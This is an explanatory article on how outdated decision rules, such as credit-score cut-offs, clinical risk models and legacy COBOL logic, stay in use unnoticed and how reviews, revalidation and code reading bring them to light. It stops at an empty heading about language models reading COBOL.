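# Why old decision rules persist unexamined in automated systems, and what brings them to light

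## What a legacy decision rule is and how it goes stale without failing

A decision rule is any condition, formula, score cut-off or filter that an automated system uses to make or influence a decision. Benefit offices, banks, hospitals and websites all use such rules, and someone introduced each one to deal with a particular problem, such as a new statute or the limits of an older computer. A legacy rule is one that stays in force after the people, law or conditions that produced it have gone or changed. Many legacy rules are still right, but others are stale, meaning that a fact they depended on no longer holds. A stale rule can go on for years producing decisions that look normal.

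Take an invented lender that refuses every applicant with a credit score under 620. (A credit score condenses a person's borrowing history into one number, higher for people likelier to repay.) The figure 620 is a cut-off, the point on the scale where the decision flips. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a loan that goes bad. It then breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults, because nine profits of $1,000 cover one loss of $9,000. Years ago an analyst went through the lender's records, saw that people scoring 620 defaulted about 10% of the time and people below that more often, and wrote 620 into the program. The rule therefore has two founding assumptions, meaning facts that must hold for it to be right: a score of 620 goes with a 10% default rate, and a default costs nine times what a good loan earns. Neither fact appears in the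 code, which contains only a comparison with 620. (The number has a real counterpart, a 620 minimum that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, in its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), dropped for new automated loan files.)

The lender's rule makes two kinds of mistake. A false refusal turns away someone who would have repaid, and a false acceptance lends to someone who defaults. Even a new, well-chosen cut-off produces both. When the analyst set the cut-off, roughly ninety of every hundred applicants scoring 619 would have repaid, and the rule refused all hundred. One refused applicant with a good record is therefore not evidence that the rule is stale, but a shift in the balance between the two mistakes would be. If the default rate at 620 has since fallen to 5%, an average loan there would earn the lender $500 (95% of $1,000, less 5% of $9,000), and the lender is refusing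 good customers for a reason that no longer holds. It is also unlikely to notice, because its records include the defaults of accepted applicants but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this gap selective labels.

### Four ways a rule goes stale

A decision rule can go stale when the law changes or a binding agreement lapses. Howard (2026), in *The Last Person Who Knows Why*, imagines a payroll program that calculates overtime differently for a few employees in one pay period a year. Perhaps a labour agreement once required the exception, and nobody removed it when the agreement expired.

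The population can change. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated the risk for British and Irish patients by a growing margin between 2001 and 2011, while the average patient got older and fewer patients died.

A rule can go stale when the system around it changes and the rule does not. Network administrators used to block internet traffic from blocks of addresses that no one had yet allocated, because nothing legitimate could come from them. Then the registries allocated the last large blocks, and real users began sending traffic from them. Vegoda (2011), in *Time to Remove Filters for Previously Unallocated IPv4 /8s*, told operators that the old filters were "no longer necessary, and in fact harmful". Web forms that check email addresses have had similar trouble since ICANN, the internet's naming authority, allowed domain endings longer than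 the familiar two or three letters. *Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group* (UASG, 2025), a review by a group that promotes support for the newer addresses, reports that 78% of 1,000 websites accepted addresses with the longer endings in 2017 and 90% did in 2025. The rate for new but short endings was higher, at 97%, as one would expect if some forms still check for length.

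Finally, a rule's purpose can disappear. Engineers on the Ariane 4 rocket kept alignment software running for about 50 seconds after the guidance system entered flight mode, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the function was kept "for commonality reasons". It was still running when the first Ariane 5 broke up. In a milder case, Anthropic engineers built an agent on an AI model that tended to finish long tasks too early as its working memory filled up, so they added periodic resets to the software around the model. The next model did not do this, and the resets became "dead weight", in the words of Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026).

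A rule can go stale in several of these ways at once, but separating them is useful because different people are in a position to notice each one. A lawyer may read the new statute and a statistician may notice a change in the population, but when a rule's purpose disappears, there may be nobody left with a reason to check it.

### Why nothing alerts anyone

The Ariane inquiry noted that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". A worn bearing gets hot and noisy, but the comparison with 620 works exactly as well in its twentieth year as on its first day, and the refusal letter that follows has the right name, date and layout.

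Operators monitor their systems, but not for outdated rules. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of guidance from Google's reliability engineers, recommends four basic measurements: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full). The lender's program could look healthy on all four for decades. The engineers do count a response that looks successful but has the wrong content as an error, and they say only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole service, can detect one. But such a test needs a correct answer to compare against. Whoever writes it for the lender will take the 620 cutoff from the specification and expect a refusal at 619, so the test will pass when the program refuses.

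Under the same guidance, engineers should never trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird", and every call to a person on duty should be urgent and need action. This is good advice because it lets on-call staff sleep, but it almost inevitably filters out slow decay, since an ageing cut-off is never urgent on any particular night.

Replacing the system may not help either. A regression test checks whether a new version of a program behaves like the old one but, as Howard points out, not whether the old behaviour was correct. A team that moves a payroll calculation from COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, into a modern language can therefore spend a great deal of money to reproduce a mistake. If the specification leaves out the assumption behind a rule, the tests will probably leave it out as well. The Ariane engineers tested the guidance unit against vibration,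 heat and similar conditions more rigorously than Ariane 5 required, but nobody ran it through the new rocket's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

Even where outcomes could show that a rule is out of date, they arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a loan default becomes known only months after the lending decision, and that fraud may be discovered only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. In the meantime, people get used to the rule. According to Howard, users adjust to an odd result and auditors learn to expect it, until a mistake passes for normal behaviour.

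### Unknown, unreviewed, and reviewed but kept

Silent persistence is when a stale rule stays in use without raising an error or prompting a review. Sometimes nobody now responsible for the system knows that the rule exists. The lender's managers may believe that a bought-in scoring service makes the decision, while a line from 1998 rejects everyone under 620 before the application reaches the service. In other cases, people know about the rule but nobody has examined it. Staff know that Howard's payroll exception is there but not why, and they leave it alone because changing it would be a nuisance.

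In the remaining case, somebody reviewed the rule and it stayed. Since 1972, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury. The threshold has never risen with inflation, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, put its 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a June letter that banks had filed some 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, and that by the GAO's count law enforcement had opened only 5.4% of them. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, had agreed with the GAO that the threshold needed adjusting, but left the change out of its next proposal for new rules. In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that officials might still raise the threshold (Roland, 2026). One can reasonably call it stale, but officials already know about it, so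 a better search for forgotten rules would not get it updated.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because a review can fail to check the assumption behind a rule. The Ariane partners examined which calculations in the guidance unit needed overflow protection. They left three unprotected, including the one that later failed, because they judged the values physically limited or the safety margin large. The inquiry found no evidence that they had used flight-path data in that analysis, and no justification for the choice in the source code. A review should count as examining a rule only if somebody checked the rule's original assumption against present conditions, not just whether the code matched its specification.

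### Ranking, rates, drift and revalidation

Two measurements used to check a score's founding assumptions are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases. The usual measure, the c-statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% should default.

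A model can rank patients well by risk and still estimate the risk itself badly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 patients its c-statistic was 0.91. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the c-statistic at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change, but no patient would then reach the 10% risk at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

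EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, went stale in this way. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises its record on 317,292 operations. At the start of the period the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did, so the predicted rate had grown from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the real one. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

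The right place for a cut-off depends on how often the outcome occurs at each score. If defaults halve at every score, a lender's scores still rank applicants as well as before, but its cut-off of 620 is now in the wrong place.

Drift is a change over time in the cases a rule sees, or in how those cases relate to the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, calls the first "data drift" and the second "concept drift". For the lender, data drift might mean that 25% of applicants now score under 620, up from 15%. The refusal rate would jump and someone may well ask why, but the cut-off could still be right. Concept drift might mean that the default rate at 620 has fallen from 10% to 5%. The cut-off would then be wrong, but charts of incoming applications might not change. Monitoring only the inputs can therefore trigger an alarm about a sound rule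 and miss a stale one. Real cases tend to involve both kinds of drift. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues also describes models of kidney injury that researchers built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed to 2012. Over that period, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and patients got older and took more medication. The models increasingly overestimated the risk, while the c-statistic stayed at about 0.75.

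Revalidation means testing a rule or model already in use against recent outcomes. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At a 10% default rate, the lender therefore needs 1,000 to 2,000 loans old enough to have defaulted, and at 5% it needs twice as many. All of these loans will have gone to people scoring 620 or more, so they don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

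A bare cut-off may escape revalidation. US bank regulators revised their advice in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers continued monitoring and the comparison of outputs with real outcomes. It excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A credit score is plainly a model under that definition, but whether "refuse if under 620" is one depends on whether anybody remembers the analyst's default tables. A rule could therefore fall outside review because its history has been lost. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms that the guidance is not enforceable.

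Evidence about how stale rules persist and how they are discovered comes from theory, programmers reading old code, official inquiries into benefit systems, long-run tests of credit and clinical scores, accident reports, inventories, and, more recently, experiments on classifiers that screen text for AI systems. The real cases in this evidence are on record because somebody found the rule, so they can show how stale rules come to light but not how many are still running.

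## Theory: why old rules are expected to last

Getting rid of a stale rule takes more than noticing it. Somebody has to find out why the rule is there, get evidence that the reason no longer holds, work out what else a change would affect, and have the authority to make the change. Somebody also has to spend time on that rule rather than another. Writers on software and organisations have described an obstacle at each of these points, and any one obstacle may be enough to keep a rule like the lender's 620 in place.

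### Nobody can say why the rule is there

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory can say why each part of the program is as it is. Naur thought documents could never fully record that knowledge.

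His main evidence is a story about two teams. One had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and the other wanted to extend it. The second team had the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from the first. Even so, several of its proposals would have added patches instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Members of the first team saw the problem immediately. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

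Naur said that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The lender's program fits this description. The analyst has retired, the comparison with 620 still runs every day, and nobody can say whether 600 would do as well. A review then stalls at the start, because nobody knows which assumption to check.

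*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes how the knowledge gets lost. It distinguishes programs that age because their owners fail to update them from programs that age through "ignorant surgery", meaning changes by people who do not understand the original design. After enough of these changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. Maintainers neglect documentation because it does not speed up the next release. The documents that do get written cover topics almost at random. A manager who likes one idea writes a memo about it, while equally important matters go unrecorded.

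Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone, and preferred discarding the old program text and starting again. That seems too strong for a single decision rule. The assumptions behind 620 fit in one sentence, which the analyst could have typed next to the number. Parnas also reports an experiment that suggests otherwise, in which he asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to read every routine carefully, suggested some changes, and ended up with a working program. But the student could check the changes by running the program, while running the lender's program doesn't reveal whether 620 came from a table of defaults, a regulator's remark or a guess.

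### The mistakes leave no record

Suppose a reviewer finds the analyst's table and wants to know whether it still holds. When the analyst set the cutoff, 12% of applicants scoring 600 to 619 would have defaulted. Lending to them would have cost the lender $200 a loan on average (88% of $1,000, less 12% of $9,000). Their default rate has since fallen to 5%, and lending to them would now earn $500 a loan. The lender's own records do not show the change, because it has not lent to anyone in that group.

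More data of the same kind would not help. Let D = 1 for a default and A = 1 for an accepted application. The lender can estimate P(D = 1 | score, A = 1), the default rate at a given score among the people it accepted. Below 620 nobody is accepted, so P(A = 1 | score) is zero and the lender has no data from which to estimate the default rate. The true rate there could be 5%, 12% or 40%, and the lender's records would be the same.

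An alert analyst might still get a clue from borrowers just above the cutoff. If the whole economy has improved, defaults among people scoring 620 to 639 will have fallen too, and the analyst could reasonably guess that the improvement extends below 620. But if the improvement came from a debt-advice scheme open only to people scoring under 620, the lender's data on existing loans would look the same as before.

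The opposite mistake is much easier to see, because if the default rate just above 620 rises, the lender loses money and finds out within months. This makes lenders more likely to tighten a rule than to loosen it. Suppose that in a recession 13% of borrowers scoring 620 to 639 default, so the lender loses $300 a loan and sensibly raises its cut-off to 640. The economy then recovers, and the default rate in that group would now be 9%, which is worth $100 a loan. But the lender no longer makes those loans, so it will never have the figures to justify lowering the cut-off unless it deliberately lends to a random few of the people it would otherwise refuse.

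A lender that replaces the cut-off with a machine-learning model still has the same difficulty if it trains the model on its own loans. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call this a direct feedback loop, where a model influences which data its successors will learn from. They add that such loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when engineers update a model infrequently.

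### Other systems depend on it

A reviewer who has both the reason and the evidence still has to predict what would happen if the number changed. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Typically the model writes its predictions to a file or log, and an engineer on another team who is short of time uses them because they are the most convenient signal available. Any later change to the model, even an improvement, then changes the other system too.

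Other departments can also come to depend on a plain cut-off, such as a lender's minimum credit score of 620, without telling the credit team. Marketing may advertise a savings account to everyone in the refusals file, and collections may define a reliable customer as one who scored 620 or more. Once the credit team has been caught out by one such dependency, it has good reason to suspect others. Because it cannot list them, it cannot promise that lowering the cut-off to 600 is safe, and the easiest choice is to leave it at 620.

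The rule also depends on other systems. People often set decision thresholds by hand, and Sculley and colleagues point out that when the model behind a threshold learns from new data, the old threshold may no longer be valid. Suppose the company that supplies the lender's credit scores corrects an error that had made them 15 points too high. An applicant who would have scored 630 last month scores 615 today, and the lender refuses a person it would have lent to at a profit. The correction made the scores more accurate, but it also made the lender's rule out of date. The lender never sees the outcomes of the applicants it now refuses as a result.

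Engineers have tools that trace which parts of a program call which others. According to Sculley and colleagues, tools that trace what uses which data were far less common, though they described one in which engineers label every data source and the software checks that the labels are complete. Without such a tool, a team may learn that a system depends on certain data only when a change to the data breaks that system. Their example is a company that changes its product numbering and feeds both the old and the new numbers to a model during the transition. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products.

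### Nobody owns the whole rule

At least three groups are involved in the lender's cut-off. A credit committee decides how much risk to take, an IT department runs the program that contains the 620, and an outside company supplies the score. The committee may well regard 620 as a technical setting, while the IT department regards it as policy. The outside company's contract covers the score but not how customers use it. All three positions are reasonable, and none of the groups will open a review. Knowledge is also divided among them. The score company may even have the evidence that the lender lacks, since some refused applicants borrow elsewhere and their repayments then enter their credit histories.

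Naur describes a milder version. A producer sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production and adapted it to each customer's site. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years, since it was being designed. Other programmers, who ran it at particular sites with full documentation and guidance, regularly had difficulties that the producer's programmers could easily resolve. This division of labour was tolerable because a difficulty prompted a call to someone who understood the system. A stale rule causes no difficulty for the people running it, so nobody calls. Official inquiries into benefit systems have found cases of the same split.

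Disagreement can delay rule changes even when all the right people meet. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* (Osadchiy, 2011) followed 180 rules of UNESCO's World Heritage Program from 1977 to 2004. A committee of 21 states uses these rules to decide matters such as which sites to list. Osadchiy found that cultural differences among the rule makers tended to delay changes, and that changes came sooner when the members had more prestige and legitimacy. The committee is very different from a bank's IT department, and it had an advantage over the lender's three groups because it met at least once a year to deal with these matters.

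### Attention goes elsewhere

Whether anybody starts a review is a question about organisations, and researchers have mostly studied it in written rulebooks. In the best-known study, *The Dynamics of Rules*, March, Schulz and Zhou (2000) traced the creation, revision and removal of rules at Stanford University. According to a 2002 review of the book, they searched and coded a large archive that included rules on the student honour system, the appointment and tenure of professors, accounting and purchasing. The study covered 1891 to 1987, according to Vakkuri's (2002) Finnish review, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*.

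Theory allows two opposite predictions about how a rule's age affects its chance of changing. If people get used to a rule and come to regard it as proper, that chance should fall with time. If circumstances change and the rule fits them less and less well, pressure to change it builds up and the chance should rise.

A rule regime is the set of people and procedures that makes the rules for some area. At Stanford, the main regime for administrative rules began in 1961 with a new administrative guide. As regimes there got older, they created fewer rules and revised fewer of their existing ones. Vakkuri's explanation is that rule makers consider the rules formed under their own regime sensible. Rules that had changed often were more likely to change again. Related rules also tended to change at about the same time, which suggests that rule makers attend to one part of a rulebook at a time.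 On this account, a cut-off that nobody has changed since 1998 is among the rules least likely to be reviewed.

In *Impermanent institutionalization*, Schulz (2003) reviewed the studies then available and reported that, in some settings, the longer a rule went unchanged, the less likely it was to be revised and the more likely it was to be removed. His explanation is that organisations tolerate some obsolescence, letting a rule become outdated until it is "obsolete beyond repair" and adjusting it no longer makes sense. He built a simulation in which this tolerance produced the observed pattern, which shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't rule out other causes.

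The average rate of revision can fall as rules age even if no single rule becomes harder to change. Some rules, such as those on travel allowances, deal with matters that change often, while others rarely need revision. The first kind are revised early, so the rules that have gone ten years without a revision are mostly of the second kind. In *The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning*, Beck and Kieser (2003) studied the personnel rules of a German bank using fixed effects, a statistical method that sets aside lasting differences between rules. They still found that experience made individual rules more stable, so rules probably do become harder to change, at least at that bank.

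Organizations still change their rules. Osadchiy reports that the German bank changed 246 rules some 655 times in eighteen years, or roughly once per rule every seven years if all of them existed throughout. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), a law review study of three US government agencies, found similar activity in a sample of 462 revised rules descending from 183 original ones. It concludes that agencies have various incentives to update rules even when they are not formally required to review them. Because the sample includes only revised rules, it cannot show how many other rules were never revised.

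These rules were also written for people to read. A clerk who applies an absurd purchasing rule can see it, and can complain about it or quietly bend it. Nobody reads the lender's 620 cutoff when the software refuses an applicant. If written rules become less likely to change as they age even though people read them, the same is probably at least as true of rules in code.

### When leaving a rule alone makes sense

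Leaving old rules unchanged can be reasonable. Schulz lists reliability, legitimacy and efficiency among the pressures in favour of unchanging rules, and an organisation gets better at working under the rules it has. Changing them is also risky. Parnas mentions early software projects in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error.

A simple condition captures the trade-off. Let p be the chance that a rule is stale, L the loss per year if it is, T the number of years it would otherwise go on running, and C the cost of the review, including any repair. The review pays when

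p × L × T > C

This leaves out interest, and it assumes that the review would find the problem and that somebody would then fix it. Suppose 200 people a year apply to the lender with scores of 600 to 619. If the cut-off is stale in the way described above, the lender forgoes $500 on each of them, or $100,000 a year. Suppose also that the chance of staleness is 10%, the rule has five years left and a review costs $60,000. The expected gain from a review is 0.10 × $100,000 × 5 = $50,000, which is less than its cost. A lender with several hundred rules of this size would be right to leave most of them alone.

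But it would be right only for a while, because the chance of staleness grows. If a rule has a 2% chance of going stale in any year, the chance that it has done so is about 10% after five years, 13% after seven and 33% after twenty. With the other figures unchanged, the review becomes worth doing in the seventh year, when p passes 12%. But the review may also take longer by then. It may take an afternoon while the analyst is still at the next desk, and months once the reason for the rule is lost. Parnas says that recreating design documents later is far harder than writing them along the way. If the time needed for a review grows faster than the chance of staleness, a review that is put off may never become worth doing.

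The condition also depends on whose losses L includes. Of the 200 refused applicants, 190 would have repaid. If each of them borrows elsewhere on worse terms and pays $1,500 more, together they lose $285,000 a year, which the lender's calculation leaves out. Including it raises the expected gain from a review from $50,000 to $192,500, more than three times the cost of the review. Much of the extra $1,500 may be only a transfer to another lender, but even if just a tenth of it were a real loss to society, the expected gain would be $64,250 and the review would still be worth doing. The lender would still be acting rationally in not doing it, because it counts only its own losses.

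The problem is worse when a mistake saves the organisation money. If a benefit office wrongly refuses 100 people $3,000 a year each, they lose $300,000 a year and the office saves the same amount. L is then negative on the office's own budget, so no review would pay for itself, however cheap. The argument that persistence is rational can therefore explain why an office keeps an outdated rule, but it justifies keeping the rule only if L includes everyone's losses. Appeals, lawsuits and regulators can be seen partly as ways to make the organisation bear those losses.

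Even a lender that cares only about its own profit may get the answer wrong, because it has to estimate L. If it looks in its own records for losses caused by refusing applicants who score under 620, it will find none, set L to zero and conclude that no review could be worthwhile.

### Has a long-lived rule passed a test?

Some people would defend 620 by saying it has worked for twenty-five years, and there is a serious idea behind this defence. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organisations as learning by keeping routines that go with success and dropping those that go with failure, so that rules come to hold lessons no current employee could state. On that view, age is evidence in a rule's favour, and a reviewer who cannot see the point of an old rule should hesitate before removing it.

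How much evidence a rule's survival provides depends on whether a failure would have been noticed. Suppose a new cut-off has a 20% chance of being too low, a 20% chance of being too high and a 60% chance of being about right. If it is too low, bad loans pile up, and each year there is perhaps a 50% chance that somebody notices and corrects it. If it is too high, the cost is invisible, and the yearly chance of correction might be 1%. If the cut-off then survives ten years unchanged, the chance that it is too low falls from 20% to about one in 4,000, so use has tested the rule for that error. The chance that it is too high rises slightly, to 23%, because ten years of survival almost rules out a cut-off that is too low but is only weak evidence against one that is too high. The chance that it is about right rises to 77%.

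The Stanford findings weaken the defence further. Vakkuri reports that new rules outnumbered removals there, so the filter was not harsh. Vakkuri also reports that the book expresses doubt that rules are simply the product of rational design or the best adaptation to circumstances. An unrevised rule may have been examined and approved several times, or it may be in a part of the rulebook that no one examined.

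A rule's survival is also evidence only about the conditions under which it has been used. If the default rate among people scoring 600 to 619 fell two years ago, the rule's good results in the twenty-three years before that have no bearing on whether the lender should refuse them today.

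## Reading old code to recover its rules

When the analyst who chose 620 has retired and nobody kept the memo, people can still read the program. Software archaeology is the study of old, poorly documented code to learn what it does and why. Rule extraction is the narrower job of recovering a system's decision rules by analysing its source code. In the Increment magazine article *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018), Bill Hinshaw, who began programming in the early 1960s, recalled that programmers had to get the business rules from an organisation's staff while learning to write the code. Decades later, the code may be the only complete copy of those rules.

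### A worked example

A COBOL program has four divisions. The first two name the program and describe the machine, the data division defines the fields, and the procedure division holds the instructions. Here is an invented fragment of the lender's program, in which the paragraph DECIDE runs once for each application.

```
DATA DIVISION.
WORKING-STORAGE SECTION.
01  APP-SCR   PIC 9(3).
01  APP-BR    PIC X(2).
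01  APP-MO    PIC 9(3).
01  WS-MIN    PIC 9(3) VALUE 620.
01  WS-MO     PIC 9(2).
01  WS-DEC    PIC X.
```

PROCEDURE DIVISION.
DECIDE.
    MOVE "A" TO WS-DEC
    MOVE APP-MO TO WS-MO
    IF APP-BR = "14"
        MOVE 640 TO WS-MIN
    END-IF
    IF APP-SCR < WS-MIN
        MOVE "R" TO WS-DEC
    END-IF
    IF WS-MO < 24 AND APP-SCR < 660
        MOVE "R" TO WS-DEC
    END-IF.
```

PIC gives the size of a field, so PIC 9(3) holds three digits and PIC X(2) holds two characters. MOVE copies a value into a field.

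The reader starts from the output. Refusal letters go to applicants whose WS-DEC is "R", so the reader looks for every statement that sets WS-DEC. The reader has to search the whole program because, as Increment explains, older COBOL lets code anywhere in a program change any variable. This program has three such statements. One sets WS-DEC to "A", for accepted, at the start, and two set it to "R".

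Next, the reader traces the conditions behind each "R". The first applies when the score is below WS-MIN, which starts at 620 and becomes 640 for an application from branch 14. The program never resets this value between applications, so after the first branch 14 application of the day, every applicant needs at least 640 until someone restarts the program. A person who scores 630 might get a loan at nine in the morning and a refusal at noon. A test that restarts the program for each application would never show this.

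The second "R" applies to applicants with less than 24 months in their job and a score below 660. But WS-MO holds only two digits, so COBOL drops the leading digit of any larger number. The program therefore treats an applicant with 102 months in the same job, or eight and a half years, as having two months.

The reader then restates each condition in business terms and asks what it is based on, such as a statute, contract, policy decision or set of figures.

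| In the code | In business terms | What somebody has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 620 | Refuse applicants scoring under 620 | Which default figures supported 620, and from which years? |
| Branch 14 sets 640 | Branch 14 applicants need 640 | Who wanted a higher bar there, and does the branch still exist? |
| 640 is never reset | After a branch 14 application, everybody needs 640 | Did anybody intend this? |
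| Under 24 months and below 660 | People new to a job need 660 | Did a credit committee approve it, and on what evidence? |
| Two-digit month field | People with 100 to 123 months in a job count as new to it | How many good applicants has the lender refused? |

A competent programmer can fill in the first two columns from the code, but filling in the third usually means asking other people and checking other records. If the lender kept a version history, a log of who changed which line and when, the programmer can at least date the branch 14 line and look for memos from that month.

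### Old systems contain rules of different ages

According to the magazine Increment, the US Defense Department launched its contract payment system, MOCAS, in 1958 and was still running it in 2018, when it had about 2 million lines of code. A manager at a software company told the magazine that, 27 years earlier, the bank where he then worked had assured him its mainframe system was "all going away", but the bank was still running it.

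A system's age is a poor guide to the age of any one rule in it. Programmers at the French tax authority have changed its income tax program every year for three decades to follow the law, so the program mixes rules from last year with others that may date from 1990. To date a rule, a reader has to trace its lines through the version history. A line that has survived for twenty years may be correct, forgotten or never executed, so a reader can use age to decide where to look first, but not to determine which of these is true.

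### The code seldom gives the reason

Even a perfect reading of the code may not show why a rule exists. Howard gives the hypothetical example of a payroll exception that could have come from an expired labour agreement, a court order, or a workaround for an older accounting system. It could also have begun as a bug in 1987, after which somebody added a compensating calculation elsewhere. All of these origins are consistent with the code, but only some justify keeping the exception. If it began as a bug, removing the exception alone would introduce a new error, because the compensating calculation would still be running.

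Comments, field names, old forms, and people who remember sometimes help recover a rule's history. When none of these has survived, Howard recommends recording the uncertainty rather than inventing a history.

He also gives an example that involved no code. In 2021 GAO paid about a million dollars for a plan to modernise its own computer systems, then dropped it for a different strategy less than eighteen months after finishing it. Its inspector general reported in 2026 that nobody had documented the decision and that later officials did not fully know the reasons for it. If an audit agency can lose the reasons for a decision within five years, a lender can easily lose the reasons for a branch rule from the 1990s.

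### What re-implementation found in France

The French Public Finances Directorate calculates income tax with rules written in M, a language it designed in 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, set out to reconstruct the whole calculation. The 2018 rules ran to 92,000 lines of M, but the calculation also used 35,000 lines of C that the directorate had not published. It had begun adding the C code in 1995 because it lacked the expertise to extend M.

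Working out what M's instructions mean took over a year, mainly because M distinguishes a box the taxpayer left blank from a box containing zero. Multiplying an amount by a blank gives a blank, while adding zero to a blank turns it into zero, so programmers had put "+ 0" in many places where it seems pointless. The researchers first typed invented households into the directorate's public online simulator and adjusted their version until the answers agreed. This gave them enough credibility that the directorate let them read the source code of its own compiler, the program that translates M, in its offices, provided they took nothing away.

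Reading the translated code then showed them some rounding rules they had been unable to work out. To round an amount, the program adds 0.50005 instead of 0.5 and drops the decimals, so 10.49996 becomes 11. The extra 0.00005 is presumably there to absorb small errors in computer arithmetic. They also checked for the fault in the lender's program, where a value left over from one calculation affects the next, and found that the French system did not have it.

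The team then checked its version against the directorate's own test cases, which lawyers write by hand each year. Many of these were written for earlier editions of the tax code and described households that the current rules would reject, but the new version matched the old system on all 476 usable cases. The researchers also generated about 30,000 further cases automatically and reduced them to 275, which covered parts of the calculation that the official cases did not. The directorate approved the new software as a replacement. The project is good evidence that outsiders can recover the rules of a large official system, given time and access, but it did not test whether those rules calculate the tax that the law requires.

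Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, studied housing benefit by starting from the law rather than the code. More than 5.5 million people receive this benefit, which costs about €18 billion a year, and its rules have accumulated since 1945. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates it with a COBOL system from about 1997 and a newer one from about 2018. The researchers judged the published COBOL unreadable, and CNAF had not published the newer code. So a lawyer and a programmer sat together for 50 hours and turned 106 pages of legal text into 7,000 lines of code, placing each passage of law next to the lines that implement it. Another 120 hours of research and other programming brought the total to one and a half to two months of work for one person.

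Writing the law out as code forced the researchers to settle details that the official programmers must also have settled, and comparing the two versions revealed choices nobody had discussed. The official form asks for a date of conception, which is medical information, probably to make the calculation easier. The form also simplifies family situations in a way that could confuse applicants. In one borderline case the system favours the claimant, possibly without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the article from the project, groups such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

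The law had errors too. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and a table of parameters was missing from another text. The researchers reported both, and an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them.

The team also interviewed ten officials in the ministries that supervise CNAF and found that the ministries have no access to its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. The ministries set CNAF targets for improvement, but CNAF chooses the targets. If CNAF reports that it cannot implement a regulation, the ministry rewrites the regulation. A reader who traces a condition in CNAF's code back to a legal text may therefore find that the text was written to suit the code. The rule would then be based on a technical limit of a system from 1997, which may no longer exist.

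This method shows where the law leaves room for choice, but it shows only indirectly how CNAF's program handles those choices. The researchers did not establish that anybody received the wrong amount. The same approach did find a bug in the official calculation of French family benefits, reported in *Catala* (2021), which introduces the programming language the team used for housing benefit.

The other limit is the amount of code. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that CNAF has 6.9 million lines of COBOL for its various benefits, nearly a thousand times the length of the housing re-implementation. The rules for one article of law may be scattered across a codebase, and the lawyers who check official programs discuss test cases with the developers but not the code itself.

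### Language models as readers of COBOL

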